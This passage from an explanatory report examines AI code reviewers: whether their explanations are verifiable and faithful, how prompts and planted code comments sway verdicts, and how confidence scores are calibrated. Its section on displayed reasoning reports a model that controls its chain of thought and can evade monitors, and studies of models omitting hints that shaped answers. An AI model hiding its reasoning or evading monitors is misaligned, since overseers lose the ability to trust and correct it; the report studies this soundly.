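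In the first experiment, showing the route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort people save by checking the route instead of solving the maze themselves. A small maze takes hardly any longer to solve than to check, but in a large one, following a highlighted line is much less work than searching for the exit.

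The form of the explanation also mattered. In the second experiment, participants who got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down") relied on wrong suggestions more than those who saw it highlighted, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

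Another experiment varied the reward instead. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent, so their over-reliance was at least partly a choice about how much effort to spend. This fits the earlier model of when to ignore, check or apply a comment, in which checking is worthwhile more often when it takes less effort.

Many review comments resemble the written directions. At the furniture shop, the AI reviewer could add two paragraphs on why missing values cause crashes and why defensive code is good practice, but the programmer would still have to search for the callers. If it instead linked to the line in the nightly job that calls `shipping_cost` without checking the address, she could see the problem in seconds. Extra text is often a problem in itself. Newman and colleagues found that 53% of developers reported AI review comments that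 were too wordy or complex.

The mazes were easier to judge than code in one respect: the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly faulty route. The explanation for the bookshop's false alarm has no visible fault. It describes a believable way for a missing address to cause a crash, but never mentions the check on the checkout page that prevents the crash.

### The case for verifiability

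*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Knowing how the AI reached its answer is usually not enough. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as when it labels a film review positive and highlights the opening praise, although the review ends in disappointment. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who notices may reject the answer or have to start from scratch.

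To support this, they list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people had done as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the experiments' results had been reported. Explanations are also hard to classify this way. Fok and Weld class the arguments about law questions in Bansal's study as not allowing verification, yet the language model's explanations in the 2026 study helped people with questions from the same test. They describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so a partial check can still be useful.

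Their argument implies that some explanations of a code review comment can prove it right but can't prove it wrong. In a maze, a valid route proves that there is a way out, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one. Similarly, one caller that skips the check is enough to prove the address warning right at the furniture shop. Suppose the warning at the bookshop named the checkout page as the caller that skips the check. The programmer could open the file and see that this is false, but she still wouldn't know whether some other caller skips it.

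She needs to know about every caller to reject the comment safely. Fok and Weld discuss a similar maze, where the AI must pick the exit with the shortest route. They predict that showing the route to the chosen exit won't help much, because a person can't tell that it is the shortest without seeing the others. Showing the shortest route to every exit would help. For the address warning, this would mean listing every caller with the line that checks the address, or a note that there is none.

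A person also needs enough knowledge to use the explanation. A core developer at the bookshop might see at once that a list of callers was missing one, while a newcomer might assume it was complete. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons actually produced the answer. A link to the nightly job proves the furniture shop's comment right even if the comment began as a guess and the model found the job later, while searching for a justification.

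### Which reasons can a developer check?

Human reviewers explain their comments in many ways, some easier to verify than others. In *Explaining Explanations*, Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 793 review comments from open-source projects such as Android, Chromium and the programming language Go. All the comments came from reviews that an earlier method had classed as useful, yet 42% made a suggestion without giving a reason. One reviewer wrote only "Let's remove this", and the developer who wrote the code had to ask why.

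The researchers identified seven types of explanation in a sample of 298 comments that gave a reason. The table gives an example of each type, using the deleted address check. The examples and the assessments of what a developer can check are illustrations and don't come from the study.

| Type of explanation | What a comment might say at the shops | What the programmer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or principle | "Our style guide requires a check before using an address." | Whether the guide contains the rule, but not whether the code will crash |
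| Similar example | "`delivery_date` checks the address first." | Whether the other function does so, but not whether this one needs to |
| Test scenario | "The nightly job will crash on a basket left by a customer with no address." | Whether the job exists and skips the check, which settles the matter if it does |
| Future implication | "A new page might call this without checking." | Very little, because the page doesn't exist yet |
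| Personal preference | "I find this version harder to follow." | Nothing, though the team can decide whether it agrees |
| Issue with the code | "`customer.address` may be `None` here." | Whether it can be, but only by finding the callers herself |
| Benefit of the suggestion | "Restoring the check makes the function more robust." | Very little, because this is true of almost any check |

Human reviewers most often explained a comment by pointing to an issue with the code (40% of the sample) or the benefit of the suggestion (25%). Another 9% of explanations gave a personal preference. The two most common types can leave the code's author to do most of the checking. This may do little harm between colleagues, because the author can ask questions and the reviewer has usually looked at the code with the project in mind. A developer who can't question an AI reviewer depends much more on its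 first comment.

Statements of an issue vary most in how easy they are to check. A developer can confirm "This variable is never used" in a few seconds if the function is short, but checking "This may be `None`" could require searching the whole repository. The type of explanation matters less than whether it names a particular line, input or caller that the developer can look at.

A scenario is especially useful when it starts where the real program can start, such as with the nightly job running or a customer opening the checkout page. Only a scenario like that can distinguish the two shops. "If `shipping_cost` receives a customer without an address, it will crash" is precise enough to test, but the function would crash at both shops, since neither version has a check any more.

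Developers can easily look up a rule, but a rule can support a comment that doesn't matter. If the bookshop's style guide did require a check in every function, the comment would cite the rule correctly but still be wrong about the crash. A developer who confirms the rule might restore the line believing she has fixed a bug.

The same reason can also persuade one person and not another. In one thread that Widyasari and colleagues describe, a reviewer asked for a variable to be declared in a particular place so that the programming language would recognize it. The code's author questioned whether this was necessary and made the change only after the reviewer cited a project rule. More experienced reviewers used a broader range of explanations and more often described what might happen in the future. Their predictions may be better than a newcomer's, but the reader has to take them largely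 on trust.

A language model can produce nearly any of these types of explanation on request. Widyasari and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) real review comments and asked it to rewrite the explanation in each as a particular type. They left out personal preference and tested 15 comments for each of the other six types. ChatGPT produced a correct explanation of the requested type in 88 of 90 cases according to the paper's abstract, or 87 according to its introduction.

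This could be useful, because a team could instruct its AI reviewer to give a scenario with every warning instead of a general benefit. But ChatGPT started from comments by people who had found something worth changing. A model asked for a scenario to support the bookshop's false alarm might well invent one, with a plausible customer and page. That scenario would be as false as the original comment, and perhaps more persuasive to someone who didn't follow it up. However, it would name a page that the programmer could open to check it.

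## Are the reasons a reviewer gives the ones that produced its comment?

A developer can sometimes check a comment without knowing how the model arrived at it. But she may also use the model's stated reasons to judge how the tool works, and so how far to trust its next comment. The reasons can only help with that if they describe what actually produced the comment.

### Plausible, true and faithful

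A model's rationale is the set of reasons it writes for its verdict. A rationale is plausible if the reader finds it convincing, true if it describes the code correctly, and faithful if it reports what led the model to the verdict.

Suppose the AI reviewer at the furniture shop writes, "The nightly job calls `shipping_cost` for customers who never entered an address," and this is true. Suppose also that the model tends to warn about missing values when a change comes from a new contributor, and that the pull request described the programmer as one. The model started from the warning, looked for code to support it, and found the nightly job. If a senior engineer had deleted the same line, the tool would have posted nothing. The stated reason describes a real bug, but the model commented because the programmer was new.

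A rationale can also be faithful but false. At the bookshop, the model might write, "This change removes the only check in the diff, so a missing address will crash the program." The deleted line may well have triggered the comment, but the crash can't happen. The rationale would still help the programmer, because she could tell from it that the model hadn't looked at the callers.

She can check whether a rationale is true by reading the code, but she can't check whether it is faithful that way. Faithfulness matters mainly for what she expects of the tool afterwards. If she believes the tool traced every caller, she may take the lack of comments on the senior engineer's next change as a sign that the change is safe.

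### How researchers test faithfulness

The usual test changes the input and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the change. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and count its explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

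Most of these experiments concern chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models' answers with features such as a pattern in where the correct options appeared. The models' explanations never mentioned these features. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The two models' unfaithful explanations were longer than their faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of a complete one.

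Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Faithfulness evidently varies widely between models, so we can't assume that either the low figures from 2025 or the best ones from 2026 apply to the model inside a particular review tool.

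Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answers. A posted comment is more like an answer, so a developer who reads only the comment probably gets the less faithful account. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in the answer. A more mundane explanation is that answers are shorter and leave more out. The percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

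In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test is too strict. No short explanation can list everything that influenced an answer, so a missing hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete. When they sampled 16 explanations per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer.

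They also replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases classified as unfaithful in the hint test, so the text had contributed to the answer in those cases even though it omitted the hint. In a related test, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows.

The dispute over whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful or merely incomplete matters less to a developer than to a researcher. Either way, if the code author's job title changed the verdict and the rationale left it out, the developer will misjudge when the tool is likely to be right.

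### Would it help to show the model's reasoning?

Vendors could display a reviewer's thinking text beside each comment if it is more revealing than the answer, but recent evidence suggests that it may become less informative. In its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

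*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card that defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. This is different from faithfulness, since a false alarm about a missing address is a mistake and the reviewer may have nothing incriminating to report. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade its monitors also comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. The results therefore don't show that Astra gives less faithful reasons for its review comments, but they make displayed reasoning less reliable as a remedy.

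Changes in how companies build models could weaken it further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal computation without writing out more text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about later models, whose reasoning steps might become completely opaque if other companies extend the technique.

### When the code stays the same but the verdict changes

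*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to code review than multiple-choice questions are. Eight models judged whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable to attack. The researchers kept the code the same but changed the text around it, varying the named author, the described consequences of a mistake, or the reported result of an earlier check.

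The table shows two of these comparisons for three commercial models, using 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 benign counterparts. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Change in the prompt | Model | Vulnerable code flagged | Benign code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about security breaches instead of a reminder that false alarms cause delays | GPT 5.2 | +21.5 | +21.7 |
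| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 | +18.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 | +20.6 |
| An earlier analysis marked the code "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |

The wording changed how willing the models were to flag code, but it didn't make them better at telling which code deserved it. The number of real problems they found and the number of false alarms rose and fell together. An earlier warning could be a good reason to look harder at some code, but a harder look should find more real problems without raising more false alarms. AI reviewers in actual use also receive such material. CodeRabbit's context includes the pull request's title and description, and findings from older checkers.

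In one case, a piece of code assumed that certain names were unique, and a duplicate would crash the program. GPT 5.2 called the code safe when the prompt didn't mention an author and when it named a junior developer as the author. When the prompt named a principal security engineer instead, GPT 5.2 called the same code vulnerable, which was correct. But the reason it gave was "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer", meaning a reference to memory that may no longer be valid. That reason was plausible but false, and it didn't mention the stated author, which was the only thing that had changed.

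GPT 5.2 switched to a correct "vulnerable" verdict in this way on nine pieces of code. Its explanation identified the actual problem in two cases, was partly right in two, and was clearly wrong in five. Some of the switches may have happened by chance, since the author's effect on GPT 5.2 was not distinguishable from zero when the researchers repeated the runs. The prompt also limited explanations to ten words, which left little room to mention other influences. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can change a verdict and that the stated reason can be false, but it doesn't measure how often rationales are unfaithful.

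Text inside the code can have a similar effect. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added the comment "correct code" to programs without changing what they did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrongly accepted 34.7% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 19.3%, even though the researchers had asked it to reason step by step.

### When asking for reasons changes the verdict

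Asking a model for reasons can affect what it decides. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen, tested five models on more than 700 small Python tasks from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct function and a buggy one. The models judged whether each function met its requirement, without running it.

The shortest prompt required only a yes or no. Another required a verdict followed by a brief explanation. The fullest required a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected function. The table shows how many of the correct HumanEval functions each model rejected.

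| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 correct functions with the shortest prompt and 120 with the fullest. The number of buggy functions it accepted fell from four to none, so it avoided four mistakes but made 77 new ones. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct functions when they only had to explain, and more when they also had to propose a fix. With explanations alone, Mistral also accepted 14.6% of the buggy functions, up from 6.7%.

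Jin and Chen's experiment works as a test of faithfulness, though they didn't design it as one. GPT-4o reviewed the same functions under different prompts, and the prompt changed its verdict on at least 77 of them. A faithful explanation of those rejections would have to mention the prompt. But when Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code, none of their named categories concerned the prompt.

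Both longer prompts asked for the verdict first. A model generates text in sequence, so the explanation it wrote afterwards can't have been a step towards the verdict. The explanation might still describe some computation that took place inside the model, but we can't be sure of that from the text alone.

All the reasons for rejecting correct functions were false, because the functions had nothing wrong with them. Across all three collections, four kinds of claim made up 87.2% of the 4,190 rationales:

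| What the model claimed | Share of rationales |
|---|---|
| The logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it | 48.2% |
| The code broke a requirement that nobody had stated | 14.1% |
| The code went wrong at a boundary, for example by using < instead of ≤ | 13.2% |
| The code broke a requirement that the model had misread | 11.7% |

Complaints about style and speed were rare. Most rationales were claims about what the code does, which a reader would take more seriously than a complaint about style.

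Jin and Chen then had GPT-4o check whether each rationale supported its own verdict, and it found contradictory or unclear rationales from all five models. The number rose from 24 with explanations to 39 with explanations and fixes for GPT-4o's own output, but fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini's. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected code that its explanation described as correct (93% of 61 contradictions). Gemini usually accepted code while describing a defect in it (88% of 147). A careful reader could notice these contradictions, but a rationale can also support its verdict without having played any part in producing it.

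For buggy functions that a model had correctly rejected, GPT-4o compared the model's rationale with the known fault. Depending on the model and the collection, 91% to 100% of rationales matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, but only 38% to 75% matched the type of bug. Both ranges are less informative than they look. Matching the symptom is easy because "This will give the wrong output" fits many bugs.

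Checking whether the model names the right type of fault can be too strict. In the paper's example, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model explained exactly this, and a developer could have fixed the bug from its explanation, but the answer counted as a mismatch because it called the fault missing logic instead of a wrong value.

Jin and Chen's remedy relies on running code instead of reading reasons. When a model rejects a function and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. What happens next depends on the results:

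- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model can judge the code again, with the failed tests as guidance. The rejection stands if two rounds don't settle the matter.

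On HumanEval, models rejected an average of 54.8% of correct functions without the filter and 16.3% with it. GPT-4o's rejection rate fell from 70.7% (slightly different from the figure in the table) to 23.2%, while the share of buggy functions it accepted rose from 0% to 1.8%.

The filter used the benchmark's own tests of correct behaviour, an advantage few teams would have. If the furniture shop's tests covered only the checkout page, the program would pass them with or without the address check, and the filter would throw out a correct warning.

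The functions were also short and self-contained, and most of the models are well behind those in use in late 2026. Newer models may well reject correct code far less often, so the rates in the tables shouldn't be read as estimates for current review tools. The checks on the rationales depend on GPT-4o, which was partly judging its own work.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

More recent studies of security holes differ on how often models' reasons are true. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the same code. But in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), people rated Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations an average of 1.942 out of 2. The studies used different models and marking schemes, so newer models may simply be better at this. Neither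 study shows whether the explanations were faithful, because comparing an explanation with the code shows only whether it is true.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found flaws in the reasoning, such as an execution path that doesn't exist, just as often when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. If this also holds for review comments, developers can infer little about a tool's reasons from its good record. A developer who catches a false step in a rationale would also learn almost nothing about whether the verdict is right, so she should check the code herself before dismissing the comment.

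### Measuring what influenced a comment

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can measure which parts of the input affected its output. These techniques are called attribution methods. SHAP, one of the best known, shares out the credit by adding parts of the input in every possible order. Suppose an AI reviewer's context contains the deleted address check and a description of the author as a newcomer, and that the chance of a warning depends on them as follows (the numbers are invented):

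| What the context contains | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| The description only | 15% |
| The deleted line only | 60% |
| Both | 80% |

The deleted line adds 55 percentage points if it comes first and 65 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 60. The description adds 10 or 20 points, depending on the order, so it gets 15. Together they account for the whole rise from 5% to 80%. LIME, another method, repeatedly removes random parts of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Some researchers look at attention, a set of weights inside the model that control how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. But a large weight doesn't show that removing the piece would have changed the output.

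Attribution could reveal that the description of the author mattered, which might never appear in a rationale. But a review is much harder to analyse than a yes-or-no answer. Somebody has to decide which number to explain, and an agent may open different files when part of its input is missing. Even 20 parts of the input give more than a million combinations, so practical tools have to estimate from a sample.

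Gao and colleagues note that existing explanation techniques don't readily transfer to AI reviewers that write whole reviews. In their experiment, the highlights that supposedly marked the most influential code came from a second prompt to the model, not from measuring the code's influence.

Attribution scores also don't answer the developer's question. If the context contained only the diff, the scores would be the same at the bookshop and the furniture shop. Even if the model had read the nightly job's file, a high score for that file would show only that it affected the comment. The developer would still have to open it to see whether the job checks the address.

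Other methods trace the computation inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates the model's intermediate state at each layer into words, to follow a hint that the written reasoning left out. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that describes in words how ideas emerge and pass between the model's layers for each piece of text it writes. A classifier trained on these descriptions looks for signs that the reasoning is unfaithful.

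With a method like this, researchers might discover that the author's job title led to a warning about an address. But they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial reviewer don't have. A trace for every piece of text would also be far longer than the review. Even the explanation for a false alarm could be faithful, as the bookshop's would be if the deleted line really did trigger the warning. Internal signals may also help predict whether an answer is correct, but a confidence score wouldn't tell the developer why the reviewer made its comment.

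### Do human reviewers report their reasons any better?

People misreport their reasons too. A colleague who warns about the missing address may be reacting to the newcomer's name while sincerely believing he is reacting to the code. Shahriar and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had first seen the random number 65 guessed 45%, and those who had seen 10 guessed 25%. Presumably few of them would have named the random number as a reason for their estimate. A developer who trusted only reviewers whose reasons are faithful would therefore have to distrust human colleagues too.

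But they have other grounds for trusting a colleague. They can ask him which files he opened, and he won't lose his knowledge of the shop's nightly jobs when a vendor replaces a model. Several colleagues are also likely to have different blind spots, whereas a model that is swayed by reassuring descriptions may be swayed by them in every project that uses it.

An AI reviewer is easier to test than a colleague in one respect, because a colleague who reviews the same change twice will remember the first time. A team can give the AI reviewer the same change with and without the description of the author and compare the results, running each version several times because comments vary by chance. If the warning about the address usually disappears when the description is removed, the team has found an influence that it couldn't have learned about from the rationale.

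## Can a confidence score show which comments to believe?

A developer who can't find out why an AI reviewer posted a comment could still use a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the comment is to be right. If the score were reliable, she could apply some comments immediately and check only the doubtful ones. Its reliability depends partly on where it comes from.

### Where a score can come from

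The easiest way to get a confidence score is to average the token probabilities that the model computes as it writes. But this average measures how likely the text is, not whether it is true. "May be `None` here" is a common phrase in code reviews, so a model may give it a high probability at both the bookshop and the furniture shop.

A tool can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. Or it can ask the model whether the comment is true or false and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the confidence score.

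Another approach is to run the same review several times and score each comment by how often it appears. If the address warning appears in eight of ten reviews, its score is 0.8. Ten reviews take ten times the computation, and the method needs a way to tell whether two differently worded comments make the same point. A mistake will also recur if its cause is present in every run. If the model never sees the checkout page, it may post the bookshop's false alarm in all ten reviews, which would give it a score of 1.0.

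Finally, researchers can train a classifier, often called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They record the activations for many outputs they know to be right or wrong, and the probe learns which patterns go with mistakes.

| Source of the score | What it requires | Available to users of a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Only if the provider releases them |
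| Stated confidence | An extra prompt | Yes, if they can prompt the model |
| Agreement among samples | Several runs and a way to match comments | Yes, at several times the cost |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | No |

Lin, Liu and colleagues (*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, 2026) say that scores based on token probabilities are generally unavailable for closed models that people use through a provider's servers. Customers of a finished review product have even fewer options. A developer can't ask Copilot for a confidence score on a comment, though she could request a second review and see whether the comment appears again.

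### Calibration and separation

Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 are right. (This describes the scores. A developer's trust can still be badly calibrated if she ignores them.) The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the comments into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between the average score and the share of comments that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more comments:

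ECE = Σ (comments in bin ÷ all comments) × |share right − average score|

Suppose 80 comments have an average confidence score of 0.9 and 60 of them (75%) are right, while another 20 have an average score of 0.4 and 8 of them (40%) are right. The gap between the average score and the share that are right is 0.15 for the first group and 0 for the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the comments, so it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

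The Brier score is the average squared difference between each comment's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the comment is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

A low ECE doesn't make scores useful. Imagine two AI reviewers that each post 100 comments, 60 of them right:

| | Scores | Right comments | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reviewer | 0.6 for all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
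| Sorting reviewer | 0.9 for 50 | 45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| | 0.3 for the other 50 | 15 | | |

Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, but the uniform reviewer's scores don't separate correct comments from incorrect ones. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The sorting reviewer has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score because most of its scores are closer to the outcome. Lee and See draw the same distinction between the calibration of a person's trust and its resolution.

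As before, a right fix saves 60 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. If a check takes ten minutes, a developer should check every comment from the uniform reviewer, for an average gain of 26 minutes per comment. She should apply the sorting reviewer's comments scored 0.9 without checking them and check the rest, which raises her average gain to 29.5 minutes and halves the number of checks.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor separation. A common method, Platt scaling, uses examples with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. If the sorting reviewer had given its two groups scores of 0.95 and 0.85, the curve could map them to 0.9 and 0.3. But no curve can separate the uniform reviewer's comments, because they all have the same score.

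A confidence score is also less able to separate correct comments from incorrect ones when the model lacks relevant information. A model that is given only the diff has no basis for scoring the comments at the bookshop and the furniture shop differently.

### Early results on generated code

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested confidence scores for code that models had written, not for review comments. They used GPT-3.5, Codex (an early OpenAI code model) and CodeGen2. The tasks were writing short functions, filling in a missing line and repairing one-line bugs. Code usually counted as correct if it passed tests the models hadn't seen, but for one large set of bugs the repair had to match the known fix exactly.

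The table shows GPT-3.5's results on 1,988 functions from real Python projects, each missing one line. Among the lines it completed with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Skill compares a Brier score with that of a constant forecast, which gives every line the overall success rate, here about 33%. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no improvement on the constant forecast.

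| Source of the score | ECE | Skill | Skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All token probabilities multiplied together | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Average token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Probability of answering "true" | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 |

GPT-3.5's raw stated confidence was worse than having no score, and Platt scaling could only flatten it to roughly the same number for every line. This brought the expected calibration error (ECE) almost to zero, which looks like success unless you also check the skill score.

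Spiess and colleagues got their best result by showing GPT-3.5 five similar lines from earlier in the experiment, and whether each had passed, before asking whether a new line was correct. Skill rose to 0.08, and to 0.15 after scaling. Five random examples didn't help. An AI reviewer could perhaps use earlier comments from the same project in this way, if someone had recorded which were right.

These models are long out of date, so the figures say little about how well a current model can judge its own work.

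### Scores for revised code

The 2026 study by Lin and colleagues is closer to code review. It tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on repairing 777 bugs, repairing 1,041 security holes, and revising code in response to 900 human review comments. The scores in the last task apply to the revised code, so they estimate whether the model followed a comment correctly, not whether the comment was right.

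The researchers suspected that averaging token probabilities hides the important ones. Most of a revision copies existing code, which is easy to predict, and the result may depend on one or two tokens. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one has 0.2, the average is still 0.98. They therefore tried using the lowest token probability as the score, as well as two other scores that focus on the least certain tokens. They also replaced the single Platt curve with several, each fitted to a group of similar examples.

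The table shows how this worked for CodeLlama-70B, the most accurate model on the review comments. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the human developer's revision exactly, apart from spacing. The last row is calculated from the model's success rate of 51.8%.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Bins used, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, one curve | 0.31 | 0.34 | 2 |
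| Lowest token probability, one curve | 0.21 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Lowest token probability, several curves | 0.10 | 0.22 | 8 |
| The success rate for every revision | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The lowest token probability was clearly better than the average, and it used much more of the scale. For nine of the 14 models, the average collapsed into a single bin on this task. But even the best version only modestly beat a constant. When the researchers counted any revision that moved the code closer to the human version as correct, CodeLlama's success rate was 72.4%. The best version of the lowest-probability score then had a Brier score of 0.22, worse than the 0.20 that a constant would get. (The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody would know the exact success rate in advance.)

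The scores worked better for bugs that a static analyser had flagged. With several curves and the exact-match standard, the lowest token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 to 0.05 across the 14 models. A team could use such scores to hide doubtful revisions. With CodeLlama, the averaged scores never rose above 0.44, so a team that required at least a 70% chance of correctness would have seen no revisions. The scores that focused on uncertain tokens supported thresholds up to 0.73.

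The lowest token probability may be less informative for review comments written by a model. Lin and colleagues suggest that a low probability sometimes means only that several correct edits are possible. Prose has far more acceptable alternatives than code, so an unlikely word in a comment may reflect a choice of phrasing.

### Signals inside the model

A probe uses a model's internal activations, so it doesn't depend on wording in this way. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) compared the activations of four models on correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks. The difference gave a direction along which correctness varied. Ranking programs by their position along this direction worked better than ranking them by token probabilities or the models' stated confidence, and it didn't require running tests.

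Some of this signal exists before the model writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes a probe trained on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using 444 programming tasks. The probe used the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether its first attempt would be correct. Given one task that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 88% of the time, or 84% after adjusting for prompt length. Prompt length alone ranked them correctly 66% of the time.

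This figure measures separation, not calibration. The probe probably detected tasks that were hard for the model. It can't have detected a mistake in the code, because there was no code yet. A similar probe on an AI reviewer might flag a diff that the model was likely to misjudge, but it couldn't distinguish a correct comment from a false alarm on the same diff.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for more specific signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features reliably predicted incorrect code. Adjusting the model's activations to correct errors worked less well, because it fixed some programs but broke others that had been correct.

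All three studies concern generated code, and the signal may be less general than it looks. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) warns that comparing correct and incorrect programs can also pick up incidental differences between them, which may explain why the signal is sensitive to changes in the data. For instance, if the incorrect programs in the training set were longer, a probe could learn to give long programs low scores.

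### Do people make better decisions with a score?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with well-calibrated scores on a task unrelated to code. Their 72 participants guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own guess and the AI's. Half of them saw a message that the AI's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers picked cases evenly from five confidence levels, and on these the AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%.

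People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their final answers more accurate. When the AI was confident, most people already agreed with it. When it wasn't, their own guesses were no better than the AI's, because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI.

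A follow-up with only nine people replaced the scores with bars showing how much each fact about a person had contributed to the prediction. The bars didn't help the participants tell when to follow the AI.

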